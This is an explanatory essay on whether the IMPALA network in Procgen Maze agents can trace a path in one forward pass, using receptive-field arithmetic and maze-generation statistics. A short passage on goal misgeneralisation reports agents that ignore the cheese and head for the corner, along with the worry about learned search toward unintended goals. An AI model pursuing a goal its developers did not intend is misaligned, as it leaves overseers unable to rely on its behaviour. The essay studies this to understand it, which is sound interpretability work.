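# Can the IMPALA network compute a path through a Procgen maze in one forward pass?

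## The maze, the network and the question

The IMPALA network is a neural network with 15 convolutional layers. It turns a picture into a choice of action. Lasse Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2018 as part of IMPALA, a system for training game-playing agents on many machines at once. Researchers now commonly use the network on Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 simple video games for testing reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In one of the games, a mouse has to find its way through a maze to a piece of cheese, and agents built on the IMPALA network can learn to get it there reliably.

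It is not obvious how the trained agents get the mouse to the cheese. A programmer would write a search that starts at the mouse or the cheese and spreads along the corridors one square at a time until it reaches the other. That takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before. The network has a fixed and rather small number of steps between picture and action, and it carries nothing over from one move to the next. Perhaps the search, or a quicker method, fits into a single forward pass, or perhaps the agents manage without working out the path. Counting the steps can settle part of this, but it requires the details of the game and the network.

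### The Procgen Maze task

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues describe a game in which a mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze until it finds the only piece of cheese. A program generates the mazes at random, with sizes distributed uniformly from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. All 16 Procgen games share 15 possible actions, which correspond to button combinations, but in the maze these have only five distinct effects, which are the four moves and doing nothing.

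The agent receives the game as a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The picture always shows a grid of 25 by 25 squares, so each square is 2.56 pixels wide. When the maze is smaller than the grid, wall fills the rest. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) notes in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that a 3 by 3 maze sits in the middle of the picture with 11 squares of wall on every side. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the accessible maze. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

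The mazes have no loops and no closed-off areas, so exactly one path joins any two open squares. Such a maze is called a perfect maze. The path length between two squares is the number of moves along that path, which can be much greater than the straight-line distance.

Procgen agents usually have no memory, as the benchmark's designers intended. Cobbe and colleagues report that in the default games, networks with a memory score about as well as networks without one. They also left out frame stacking, the common practice of showing the network several recent pictures together. The network's output therefore depends only on the current picture. A forward pass is one run from picture to action probabilities, and the network runs a new one for every move of the mouse.

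An agent with a memory can try a corridor, find a dead end, come back and take the other branch. An agent without a memory acts only on the current picture, which at a given square is the same on the way out as on the way in (the drawing of the mouse may differ a little). If its network gave a high probability to entering the dead end, it gives the same high probability to entering it again. The agent gets away from the dead end only because it draws its actions at random from the probabilities. To reach the cheese without much wandering, it has to pick the right branch from the picture alone.

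A forward pass only has to produce the next move, not the whole path. At a junction, though, choosing the next move is nearly as hard as finding the whole path, because which branch leads to the cheese can depend on a single opening on the far side of the maze. Closing that opening and making another elsewhere can change the correct move even though the maze near the mouse looks the same.

### Moving the cheese

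In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to study a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents on mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested them on mazes with the cheese in a random place. The agents tended to ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

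A follow-up experiment in the same work placed the cheese anywhere within an n by n region of grid squares at the top right, and varied n. The chart of results by Langosco and colleagues shows values of n from 1 to 16. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the trained networks more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They count fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, and work mainly with n = 5. Each network had trained on 100,000 generated mazes over 200 million timesteps.

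The region where the cheese can be placed covers the whole of any maze its size or smaller. Even the n = 5 agent, with a region of 5 by 5 squares, therefore encountered small mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. At n = 15, this was true of every maze up to 15 by 15.

The agents became a test case because they bear on an older worry in AI safety. A trained system might contain a search of its own, with a goal that its makers did not choose, or it might only have learned a set of cues that worked in training. The two kinds of system can behave alike under training conditions. They should behave differently in unfamiliar surroundings, where a search would still find routes to the system's goal but the cues would stop working. A maze is about the simplest place to look for this difference. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimisation, and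 that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without it.

Before releasing results on the n = 5 agent, TurnTrout asked readers to assign probabilities to whether the network had a single objective over which it in some sense plans, several goals that different contexts activate, or something stranger. He also asked them to guess the algorithm. One reader suggested that the network might divide the maze into patches, note which points on each patch's edge connect, and join the patches. Another expected something like diffusion from both the cheese and the mouse, mixed with rules of thumb such as going to the top-right corner first. Mini and colleagues later concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context.

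That conclusion concerns where the mouse goes and leaves open how it gets there. An agent heading for the top-right corner still has to choose the branch that leads to it, just as it would if it were heading for cheese in the same spot.

### The network, layer by layer

The IMPALA network passes the picture through three blocks of the same design. Each block starts with a convolution, which computes a weighted sum of the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around each position in its input, using the same weights everywhere. It does this with many sets of weights, each of which produces its own map, or channel. One channel might respond to vertical walls, another to the colour of cheese. Because each sum covers only a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, one convolution can carry information at most one position in any direction, including diagonally.

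A max-pooling layer follows the opening convolution. It moves a 3 by 3 window across each channel, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest value in each window. This halves the number of positions along each side and doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions.

Two residual blocks follow, each with two convolutions. Before each convolution, the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum, which cannot express a condition like "the next square has been reached and this square is not a wall". At the end of each block, a skip connection adds the block's input to the output of the second convolution. The two convolutions therefore only need to compute a correction, and information can also bypass them unchanged.

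The table follows a picture through all of this. The "maze agents" are the networks of Langosco and colleagues.

| Part | Operation | Positions a side afterwards | Channels, standard version | Channels, maze agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | colour image | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Block 1 | entry convolution, 3 by 3 | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| | max-pooling, 3 by 3, stride 2 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| | residual block, two convolutions | 32 | 16 | 64 |
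| | residual block, two convolutions | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| Block 2 | entry convolution, 3 by 3 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| | max-pooling, 3 by 3, stride 2 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| | residual block, two convolutions | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| | residual block, two convolutions | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Block 3 | entry convolution, 3 by 3 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| | max-pooling, 3 by 3, stride 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| | residual block, two convolutions | 8 | 32 | 128 |
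| | residual block, two convolutions | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Flattening | all maps into one list, then ReLU | none | 2,048 numbers | 8,192 numbers |
| Dense layer | weighted sums of the whole list, then ReLU | none | 256 units | 256 units |
| Outputs | scores for the actions; value estimate | none | 15 and 1 | 15 and 1 |

Unlike the earlier layers, the dense layer can combine the top-right corner of the maze with the bottom-left in a single step, because each of its 256 units takes a weighted sum over the entire list. The network then turns the 15 scores into probabilities. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the value estimate, which is a forecast of future reward, but the network does not use it to choose a move.

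The number of convolutions at each map size affects any search the network could do. One convolution works on maps with 64 positions a side, five on 32, five on 16 and four on 8. The game grid has 25 squares a side, so maps of 32 have enough positions for every square, but maps of 16 do not. In the third block's maps of 8, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, or 8/2.56 ≈ 3.1 grid squares, so each position has to represent a patch of several squares.

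The other detail is that the usual code has no ReLU between the last convolution of one block and the entry convolution of the next. Without a nonlinearity between them, the two convolutions can do no more than one larger weighted sum could. This happens twice in the network, so the 15 convolutions give fewer than 15 separate chances to apply a condition.

The channel widths of the maze agents take some inference. Mini and colleagues report 128 channels on maps of 16 by 16 positions in the middle of the network, four times the standard 32, and 3.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) in all. If every convolution is four times as wide as in the standard version, the widths are 64, 128 and 128, and the total follows from arithmetic. A 3 by 3 convolution from a channels to b channels has 9ab weights and b constants. Added up over the 15 convolutions this gives 1,551,616 parameters. The dense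 layer has 8 × 8 × 128 × 256 weights and 256 constants, or 2,097,408 in total, and the outputs add 4,112. The sum is 3,653,136, about 4 per cent above the published figure. That is near enough to make the fourfold width very likely. (Counted in units of 2²⁰, as computer memory often is, the sum comes to 3.48 million, which may be where the 3.5 came from. This is a guess.)

By the same arithmetic, the standard version has about 626,000 parameters. Cobbe and colleagues compared networks with one, two and four times the usual number of channels, so fourfold width is also the largest they tried. Wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while a much smaller network with only three convolutions, long the standard for Atari games, almost completely failed to train. Widening the network added no layers, so the widest version can represent more information at every position but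 has no more steps in which to process it.

Langosco and colleagues removed the recurrent part, which gave the network a memory, from the original 2018 design. The rest is still commonly used as an image encoder, the part of an agent that processes visual input. *Impoola* (2025), for example, uses the IMPALA network as a baseline across all of Procgen, compares it with other encoders at several widths, and proposes a variant built on average pooling.

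### Breadth-first search

The natural algorithm for a maze is breadth-first search, which visits squares in order of their distance from a starting point. Take a maze with five open squares:

```
A  B  C  D
   E
```

The mouse is on B and the cheese is on D. The search starts from the cheese and gives D the number 0. In round 1 it marks every open square next to D, which is only C, with a 1. In round 2 it marks the unmarked neighbours of C, so B gets a 2. In round 3 it gives A and E a 3. Each number is the path length from that square to the cheese. The mouse looks at the three squares next to it, finds 3, 1 and 3, and moves to C.

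The marks are of no use at the junction until they reach it from the cheese. If the corridor between C and the cheese were 40 squares longer, it would take 40 more rounds to tell C apart from A and E. An ordinary program works through the squares one after another, but a machine that updates the whole grid at once can push the marks forward along all corridors together. The number of rounds then depends only on the path length, so extra dead ends need not add any. This parallel version is a flood fill. It suits a convolutional network rather well, because each round applies the same local rule at every square: an open square becomes marked if one of its neighbours is marked.

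The first difficulty is the network's depth. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, a path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right takes at least 48 moves, 24 to the right and 24 up, and the network has only 15 convolutions. If the flood advanced one square per convolution, it would cover less than a third of the path. After each pooling, however, it can advance further per convolution, because a step between neighbouring positions covers more of the maze.

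### Is search ruled out?

In a 2023 online discussion of the maze agents, a commenter asked Turner, who had supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, whether a larger network, a different architecture and enough training could lead to an explicit path-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A*. Turner answered that this was "basically ruled out" unless the architecture changed quite a bit. As far as he could tell, search was very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks.

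Dijkstra's algorithm and A* are both relatives of breadth-first search. Dijkstra's algorithm handles maps on which some steps are longer than others. In a maze every step has the same length, so it visits the squares in breadth-first order. A* adds an estimate of the remaining distance, so that it searches promising squares first. This can save a lot of work on an ordinary computer, but would help little in a network that updates the whole grid at once, because such a network is limited by the number of rounds it can run. The flood fill is therefore the more favourable version to test, and if it does not fit into the network, a literal A* is unlikely to fit either.

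The commenter thought that a network that did learn such an algorithm would be better at getting the cheese, perhaps with a sudden jump in performance, and that the existing agent might be too weak for people to learn much from it about more capable ones. Turner disagreed, because he thought the agent was very capable at its task. If he was right about that, and also right that the agent doesn't search, then good maze-solving does not need search, at least in mazes like these. That would be an interesting finding, so the grounds for "ruled out" are worth checking.

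Turner's reply gave no count of layers or steps, and it contains two claims of different strength. The weaker is that search is awkward for a convolutional network, meaning that training is unlikely to find it, and the stronger is that search is ruled out, meaning that no setting of the weights would produce it. Counting steps can support the stronger claim for a particular algorithm and path length, but it provides little evidence about what training tends to find. The commenter's proposal also combines changes with very different effects. Adding channels would not change the number of steps, while adding layers or running the network repeatedly over its own output would increase it. A conclusion about breadth-first search would not cover every way of finding a path. The reader who imagined the network joining up patches had in mind a method that does not advance step by step along the corridors.

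The dispute can be split into three questions. Does information from the whole maze, including the far corner, reach the units that determine the move? If so, does one forward pass have enough steps to trace the path through the corridors square by square? If not, could a faster method find the same path in the steps available?

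## How far information can travel through the layers

A square in the far corner of the maze can influence the mouse's move only if the layers carry information about it to the outputs. Each convolution or pooling moves information at most one position. The spacing between positions doubles at each of the three poolings, so a one-position move covers twice as much distance in the picture after each pooling.

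The usual measure of how far information can travel through the layers is the receptive field. A unit is a single number in a feature map, and its receptive field is the set of input pixels that can influence it. Changing a pixel outside that field cannot alter the unit's value, whatever the weights.

### The receptive field, layer by layer

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give formulas for the size and location of receptive fields. Their sum runs backwards from the output, but it gives the same result from front to back. Let r be the width of the field in pixels, j the spacing in pixels between neighbouring positions in a layer's input, k the width of the window that the layer reads, and s the number of positions that the window moves at a time. Each layer then changes r and j as follows:

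r becomes r + (k − 1) × j

j becomes j × s

At the input, r and j are both 1. The first convolution has k = 3, so the field grows to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels. The first pooling also has k = 3 and widens the field to 5. Its window moves two positions at a time, so j becomes 2, and the next convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2. A ReLU acts on each position separately (k = 1), so it adds nothing.

The table extends the sum to all 18 layers whose outputs each depend on a neighbourhood of inputs. The radius is the distance from the centre of the receptive field to its edge, measured in grid squares of 2.56 pixels. The last column gives the number of positions whose field contains the whole picture.

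| Layer | Spacing of its input, pixels | Field afterwards, pixels | Radius, grid squares | Positions covering the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, entry convolution | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | none |
| Block 1, pooling | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | none |
| Block 1, residual convolution 1 | 2 | 9 | 1.6 | none |
| Block 1, residual convolution 2 | 2 | 13 | 2.3 | none |
| Block 1, residual convolution 3 | 2 | 17 | 3.1 | none |
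| Block 1, residual convolution 4 | 2 | 21 | 3.9 | none |
| Block 2, entry convolution | 2 | 25 | 4.7 | none |
| Block 2, pooling | 2 | 29 | 5.5 | none |
| Block 2, residual convolution 1 | 4 | 37 | 7.0 | none |
| Block 2, residual convolution 2 | 4 | 45 | 8.6 | none |
| Block 2, residual convolution 3 | 4 | 53 | 10.2 | none |
| Block 2, residual convolution 4 | 4 | 61 | 11.7 | none |
| Block 3, entry convolution | 4 | 69 | 13.3 | 1 of 256 |
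| Block 3, pooling | 4 | 77 | 14.8 | 1 of 64 |
| Block 3, residual convolution 1 | 8 | 93 | 18.0 | 9 of 64 |
| Block 3, residual convolution 2 | 8 | 109 | 21.1 | 25 of 64 |
| Block 3, residual convolution 3 | 8 | 125 | 24.2 | 49 of 64 |
| Block 3, residual convolution 4 | 8 | 141 | 27.3 | 64 of 64 |

These figures are calculated from the architecture, not measured. A receptive field can be wider than the image, in which case part of it covers the padding, the extra rows and columns that the layers add around their feature maps.

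The last column also depends on where the fields lie, which the padding determines. The software package duo_ai contains a PyTorch version of the network that pads every convolution and pooling by one position on each side. With this padding, the formulas of Araujo and colleagues put the centres of the final fields at pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56, with the pixels along one side of the picture numbered 0 to 63. The field centred on pixel 0 is the one whose centre is farthest from the opposite edge, at 63 pixels. It extends 70 pixels from its centre, so it covers the whole picture, and so do the other 63 fields.

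The final receptive fields cover the whole picture with a margin of only 7 pixels, less than three grid squares. One convolution earlier, the radius is 62 pixels, and the field at the corner position just misses the picture's last row and column. Some software pads the pooling layers on one side only, which shifts all the field centres by 7 pixels but leaves the margin the same.

Most of the reach comes from the wider spacing that pooling creates between neighboring positions. Without pooling, the fifteen convolutions would reach only 15 pixels in each direction, about 6 grid squares. In the actual network, the last four convolutions alone account for 32 of the 70 pixels.

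The table describes the longest route through the network, but the skip connections also create shorter ones. Information can go through or around each of the six residual blocks, which gives 2⁶ = 64 routes. Araujo and colleagues show that if all the routes centre on the same pixel, as they do here, the network's receptive field is the largest of any route, so the skip connections do not reduce it. The shortest route uses only the three entry convolutions and the three poolings, and extends 14 pixels, or 5.5 grid squares. A route must extend at least 63 pixels to connect the corner position with the opposite edge, and only three of the 64 routes do. One goes through all six residual blocks, and the other two each skip one of the residual blocks in block 1.

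### The dense layer

The dense layer combines all 64 final positions in one step, so the convolutions do not have to carry information from corner to corner. Every pixel is within 7 pixels, both horizontally and vertically, of the centre of a final position's receptive field. Information about each part of the maze can therefore reach the dense layer through a nearby position, even if distant positions barely respond to that part.

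This layer also holds most of the network's weights. *Impoola* reports 83.76 per cent for the standard version, and the earlier parameter count gives about 57 per cent for the wider maze agents.

Information from the whole maze can therefore reach the network in two independent ways. Mini and colleagues remark in passing that the agent sees the whole maze at once, and the calculation supports this, at least for the final layers. If the network cannot find a path, limited reach is not the reason. But reach alone does not show that the network can find one, because tracing a path takes a chain of dependent steps and the dense layer supplies only one.

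The experiments in *Impoola* give some idea of how much Procgen agents need a dense layer connected to every position. *Impoola* replaces the flattened list with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean over all positions. In the standard version, the dense layer then receives 32 numbers instead of 2,048 and can no longer give the top-right corner a different weight from the bottom-left. Any information about location has to come from the convolutions, which can derive it from the padding at the picture's edges. The agents did better with average pooling, and the largest version scored 17 per cent higher on new levels than the IMPALA network, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

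The idea came from a programming mistake in an experiment on removing weights. The mistake removed nearly all of the dense layer and nothing else, yet the agent still performed well. In many of these games, the convolutions can apparently do most of the combining of information from different parts of the image. But the published gain is an average over all 16 games, and a maze may require comparing distant places more than most of them do.

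### Halfway through the network

The receptive fields in the middle of the network are much smaller. Mini and colleagues found, at the layer after the first residual block of block 2, eleven channels that track the cheese. The receptive field there is 45 pixels wide, with a radius of 22 pixels, or 8.6 grid squares, so a unit cannot respond to anything much more than 9 squares away, horizontally or vertically.

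At this layer, the field of a unit at the centre of the map covers the whole of a maze up to 17 by 17 squares, but no unit's field covers a full 25 by 25 maze. If the mouse is in the bottom-left corner of a full-size maze and the cheese is in the top-right, they are about 61 pixels apart in each direction, too far for any one unit at this layer to respond to both. The first layer where a unit's field can include both is the entry convolution of block 3, the eleventh of the fifteen convolutions. Anything that depends on both ends of a full-size maze therefore has to be computed in the last five convolutions or in the dense layer.

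Mini and colleagues used this locality to interpret channel 55, a cheese-tracking channel with positive values at the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere. They suspected that the negative values were noise, partly because units far from the cheese mostly reflect their own part of the maze. In a footnote, they report that cheese pixels in the top-left corner of the screen can affect only a 5 by 5 area of the 16 by 16 grid, while cheese pixels in the middle can affect a 10 by 10 area. They include a plot for the corner case.

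The footnote is about the set of units that one pixel can influence, which Le and Borji (2017) call a projective field. This is the reverse of a receptive field, and *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* explains how to calculate both. The same arithmetic gives the projective field's maximum size. Neighbouring positions at this layer are 4 pixels apart, and a pixel can influence those whose centres are within 22 pixels. For the top-left pixel, these are the centres at 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 along each axis, so the maximum is 6 by 6. A pixel in the middle can influence positions on both sides, so its maximum is 11 or 12 along each axis, depending on how it lines up with the centres.

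| Location of the pixel | Reported footprint | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | 5 by 5 | 6 by 6 |
| Middle of the picture | 10 by 10 | 11 or 12 a side |

The maximum is for a single pixel. A piece of cheese is two or three pixels wide, which would raise the maximum in the corner to 7 by 7 and widen the gap a little.

A measured footprint can be smaller than the maximum because the outermost positions respond too faintly to notice. Ten layers lie between the picture and this point, eight convolutions and two poolings. A route from a unit back to the picture can pass through any of three horizontal neighbours at each layer, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. Away from the edges, 4,047 of them end directly below the unit, 137 end 16 pixels to the left, and only 9 end 20 pixels to the left. If all routes carried equal weight, the sixth position would respond about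 450 times more weakly than the first and would be hard to see in a plot of the activations. Leaving out positions this faint gives 5 positions in the corner and 9 or 10 in the middle, which agrees well with the footnote.

Other causes are possible. Max-pooling removes a change to any value that stays below the largest in its window, and a ReLU removes a change if its input is negative both before and after. Padding on one side only would reduce the maximum in the corner to exactly 5, but leave the maximum in the middle at 11 or 12. The 10 may also have been calculated by doubling the 5. None of this affects Mini and colleagues' point, since even at the maximum, a corner pixel cannot affect most of the map.

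### The effective receptive field

The same imbalance between routes affects the final layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) defines a unit's effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible influence on it. The paper measures influence by the gradient, which is how much the unit's value changes when a pixel changes slightly. Influence fades towards the edge of the field because pixels there have far fewer routes to the unit than pixels near the centre.

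Luo and colleagues give an exact solution for the simplest case, a stack of n convolutions with equal weights, no nonlinearity and windows k positions wide. In one dimension, the influence of a pixel is the probability that a random walk of n steps ends on it. For large n, the distribution of influence approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance n(k² − 1)/12. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the same process as diffusion, in which each layer spreads a pixel's intensity evenly over its neighbourhood.

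Because the width of a Gaussian grows with the square root of its variance, the effective field grows like √n. The theoretical field grows like n, so the effective field takes up a shrinking fraction of it as the network gets deeper. In tests on constructed networks, Luo and colleagues measured a growth exponent of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. With random weights and ReLUs, the field's shape was nearly Gaussian.

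Applying this to the IMPALA network gives a rough estimate. For k = 3, each layer adds a variance of 2/3 in units of its own spacing, or 2j²/3 in square pixels. The network has two layers that read an input with spacing 1, six with spacing 2, six with spacing 4 and four with spacing 8. The total is

2/3 × (2 × 1² + 6 × 2² + 6 × 4² + 4 × 8²) = 252

The standard deviation is √252 ≈ 15.9 pixels, or about 6 grid squares. This assumes equal weights and no skip connections. It also treats max-pooling as averaging, which is reasonable if each value in a window is about equally likely to be the largest.

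Two standard deviations in each direction span about 63 pixels, almost exactly the width of the picture, so a final position near the centre would respond noticeably to most of the maze. For a final position in the corner, the opposite edge is four standard deviations away, where the Gaussian has dropped to about 1/2,600 of its peak. The real influence would be weaker still, because the receptive field, unlike a Gaussian, has an outer limit.

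The pooling layers also enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues compared a network of 15 ordinary convolutions with one in which three of the 15 moved their windows two positions at a time, and the second network had a much larger effective field. The IMPALA network is similar to that second network, although it takes its two-position steps in separate pooling layers.

Skip connections have the opposite effect, because they add shorter routes. The shortest route through the IMPALA network bypasses every residual block and has a variance of 28. The convolutions in the residual blocks supply the other 224. If we assume that half the weight goes through each residual block and half goes around it, the variance is 28 + 112 = 140 and the standard deviation is about 12 pixels, or 4.6 grid squares. If nearly all of it goes around, the standard deviation is only about 5 pixels, or 2 squares.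 The real proportions depend on the network's weights.

Training seems to widen the effective field again. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to divide street scenes into regions such as road and buildings. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to nearly 150 afterwards. The effective field also grew considerably in another residual network, trained to classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, but it did not fill the picture even though the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide. If the maze agents' field also grew by half, as in the street-scene network, it would go from 12 pixels to 18, or about 7 squares. This is a guess, because a wide field may help an agent find distant cheese more than it helps a network label street scenes.

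A direct measurement on the trained maze agents would be better than any of these estimates. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes a suitable method, which takes the gradient of a chosen position, averaged over its channels, with respect to every pixel, keeps the positive part, and adds up the results over many pictures. For the maze agents, the pictures would have to be mazes of different sizes, because in small mazes the outer part of the picture is all wall, and changing it may have little effect.

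The network could still use distant information if its effective field were narrow. The dense layer can collect that information from positions near its source, and the convolutions can also carry it at full strength if they have suitable weights. The Gaussian comes from spreading a signal evenly or at random, but a convolution can instead give all its weight to one neighbour, which copies the signal one position over without weakening it. A residual block can write the copy into a spare channel so that the skip connection does not mix it with the original. Repeating this through the layers could carry a single fact, such as the presence of cheese in the far corner, across the entire picture. However, the signal would cross walls as easily as open squares, so its arrival would not show whether a corridor leads to the cheese.

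## How long the paths in Procgen mazes are

The number of rounds a flood fill needs depends on the path length, which depends on how Procgen generates its mazes.

### How a level is made

Procgen first picks a random maze size and fills the maze with wall. It then treats every second square in each direction, starting from the corner, as a room, meaning a square that always ends up open. *MarbleMaze*, an account of another game's maze generator, describes the same layout, with rooms only at even coordinates and walls at the odd coordinates between them. The generator can open only the wall squares that lie directly between two neighbouring rooms.

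A maze of n by n squares whose rooms reach all four edges has m = (n + 1)/2 rooms a side, so n must be odd. (In the 10 by 10 grid that *MarbleMaze* uses as its example, the last row and column contain no rooms.) Cobbe and colleagues give the range as 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 without mentioning odd sizes. But only an odd maze can be exactly centred in a 25 by 25 grid, and the sizes that Mini and colleagues mention, 3, 5, 7 and 13, are all odd, so there are 12 possible sizes. If the draw is uniform, each size makes up about 8.3 per cent of the levels.

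The generator uses a randomized version of Kruskal's algorithm to decide which walls to open. Each room starts in its own group. The algorithm goes through the walls between neighbouring rooms in random order. If the rooms on either side of a wall belong to different groups, it opens the wall and merges the groups. Otherwise it leaves the wall closed.

A 5 by 5 maze has nine rooms, which we can label A to I from the top left to the bottom right, and 12 walls that the algorithm could open. The table shows one possible order.

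| Draw | Wall between | Result | Groups of two or more rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E and F | opens | EF |
| 2 | A and D | opens | AD, EF |
| 3 | C and F | opens | AD, CEF |
| 4 | H and I | opens | AD, CEF, HI |
| 5 | B and E | opens | AD, BCEF, HI |
| 6 | B and C | stays closed | AD, BCEF, HI |
| 7 | F and I | opens | AD, BCEFHI |
| 8 | E and H | stays closed | AD, BCEFHI |
| 9 | D and G | opens | ADG, BCEFHI |
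| 10 | A and B | opens | all nine rooms |
| 11 | D and E | stays closed | all nine rooms |
| 12 | G and H | stays closed | all nine rooms |

In the finished maze, dots mark the opened walls and # marks the squares that are still wall:

```
A . B # C
. # . # .
D # E . F
. # # # .
G # H . I
```

The mouse starts at G. Its path to C, in the top-right corner, goes through D, A, B, E and F and takes 12 moves, although C is only four squares right and four squares up. Room H is two squares to the right of the mouse but 14 moves away.

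The result is always a perfect maze. Each opening joins two groups of rooms that were not connected before, so it cannot complete a loop. It also reduces the number of groups by one, so connecting all m² rooms takes exactly m² − 1 openings. *How Mazes Work* explains that the openings form a random spanning tree, a set of links that connects every point of the grid without a loop.

Because there is only one path between any two squares, any route that never turns back is the shortest. A maze-solver therefore only has to find which branch leads to the cheese, without comparing routes by length. Chaser, a Procgen game similar to Pac-Man, can have several paths between two squares. Its generator also starts with Kruskal's algorithm, but then removes walls until no dead ends remain, which creates loops.

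### The shortest and longest possible paths

The path from the mouse's corner to the top-right corner takes at least 2(n − 1) moves, or 48 in a full-size maze. The longest possible path visits every room once. It takes m² − 1 steps between rooms, and each step is two moves, so the path is 2(m² − 1) moves long. One example is a corridor that runs back and forth across the maze, row by row. Kruskal's algorithm can produce this maze, as it can any perfect maze, because the walls it must remove may come first in the random order.

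If m is odd, the back-and-forth corridor ends in the top-right corner. If m is even, it ends in another corner, and no path through every room can end in the top right. If the rooms are coloured like a chessboard, each step between rooms changes the colour, so a path through all m² rooms ends on the opposite colour from the one it started on when m is even. But the bottom-left and top-right corners have the same colour, so a path between them must miss at least one room, which lowers the maximum to 2(m² − 2).

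| Side of maze, n | Rooms a side, m | Levels of this size or smaller | Least moves to top-right corner | Most moves to top-right corner | Most moves to any square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 17% | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 4 | 25% | 12 | 28 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 33% | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| 11 | 6 | 42% | 20 | 68 | 70 |
| 13 | 7 | 50% | 24 | 96 | 96 |
| 15 | 8 | 58% | 28 | 124 | 126 |
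| 17 | 9 | 67% | 32 | 160 | 160 |
| 19 | 10 | 75% | 36 | 196 | 198 |
| 21 | 11 | 83% | 40 | 240 | 240 |
| 23 | 12 | 92% | 44 | 284 | 286 |
| 25 | 13 | 100% | 48 | 336 | 336 |

These figures follow from the layout rather than from published measurements. Half of all levels are 13 by 13 or smaller, and one in twelve is full size.

If the cheese has to be in the top-right k by k squares, as in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, and the maze is larger than that region, the minimum path length is 2(n − k) moves. In a full-size maze, this is 40 moves for the agent trained with a 5 by 5 region and 20 moves for the agent trained with a 15 by 15 region.

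Even the longest path, at 336 moves, fits within an episode. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives the time limit for Procgen mazes as 500 steps. Random generation will practically never produce a full-size maze with a path that long, but a researcher could draw one by hand to test an agent, for example with the interactive maze plotter described in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024).

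### Typical path lengths

Nobody seems to have published a distribution of path lengths in Procgen mazes. Mini and colleagues computed path distances in thousands of mazes, but used the distances to predict where the mouse would go. Measuring the lengths directly would not be difficult. *C-Procgen* (2023), a reworked version of the benchmark, lets users control more than 200 settings, including map dimensions, so a short program could generate mazes of each size and count the moves in each path. Until someone does this, the typical lengths have to be calculated.

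For the smallest mazes, the path lengths can be calculated exactly. In a 3 by 3 maze, the path to the top-right corner always takes 4 moves. There are 192 possible 5 by 5 mazes, few enough to work out the probability of each one. At each step of Kruskal's algorithm, the next wall to open is equally likely to be any wall that still separates two groups. The probability of a particular order of openings is a product of eight fractions, and the probability of a maze is the sum over all the orders that produce it. The path takes 8 moves in 88.6 per cent of cases, 12 moves (as in the example above) in 10.4 per cent and 16 moves in 1.0 per cent. The average is 8.5 moves, so detours add little on average in mazes this small.

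The most common of the 192 mazes comes up about twice as often as the rarest, but this hardly affects the path lengths. If all 192 were equally likely, the percentages would be 88.5, 10.4 and 1.0. O'Reilly's *Kruskal's (Randomized)*, a summary from the handbook *Mazes for Programmers*, calls Kruskal's mazes largely unbiased and notes their similarity to mazes from the Aldous-Broder and Wilson algorithms, which produce every perfect maze with equal probability.

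Larger mazes have far too many possibilities to go through by hand, but researchers have studied a closely related object, the minimum spanning tree. Suppose each wall has a random weight. The minimum spanning tree is the set of openings that connects all the rooms with the lowest total weight, and Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the walls from the lowest weight to the highest. Random weights put the walls in random order, so a Procgen maze is a minimum spanning tree of this kind. In simulations on large square grids, the path length between two points grows roughly as the straight-line distance to the power 1.22, so doubling the distance multiplies the path length by about 2.3. For mazes in which every layout is equally likely, mathematicians have proved that the exponent is exactly 1.25.

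An exponent only says how fast the lengths grow, so an estimate also needs a starting value. The 5 by 5 average of 8.5 moves can serve as one:

average path length ≈ 8.5 × ((n − 1)/4)^1.22

For a full-size maze this gives an average of 76 moves. But the exponent of 1.22 describes large grids, and 13 rooms a side is not large. Between the 3 by 3 and the 5 by 5 maze, the distance doubles and the average length goes from 4 to 8.5 moves, an exponent of only 1.09. At that rate, the full-size average would be 60 moves. The exponent presumably rises from 1.09 towards 1.22 as the mazes get bigger, which would put the full-size average between 60 and 76 moves.

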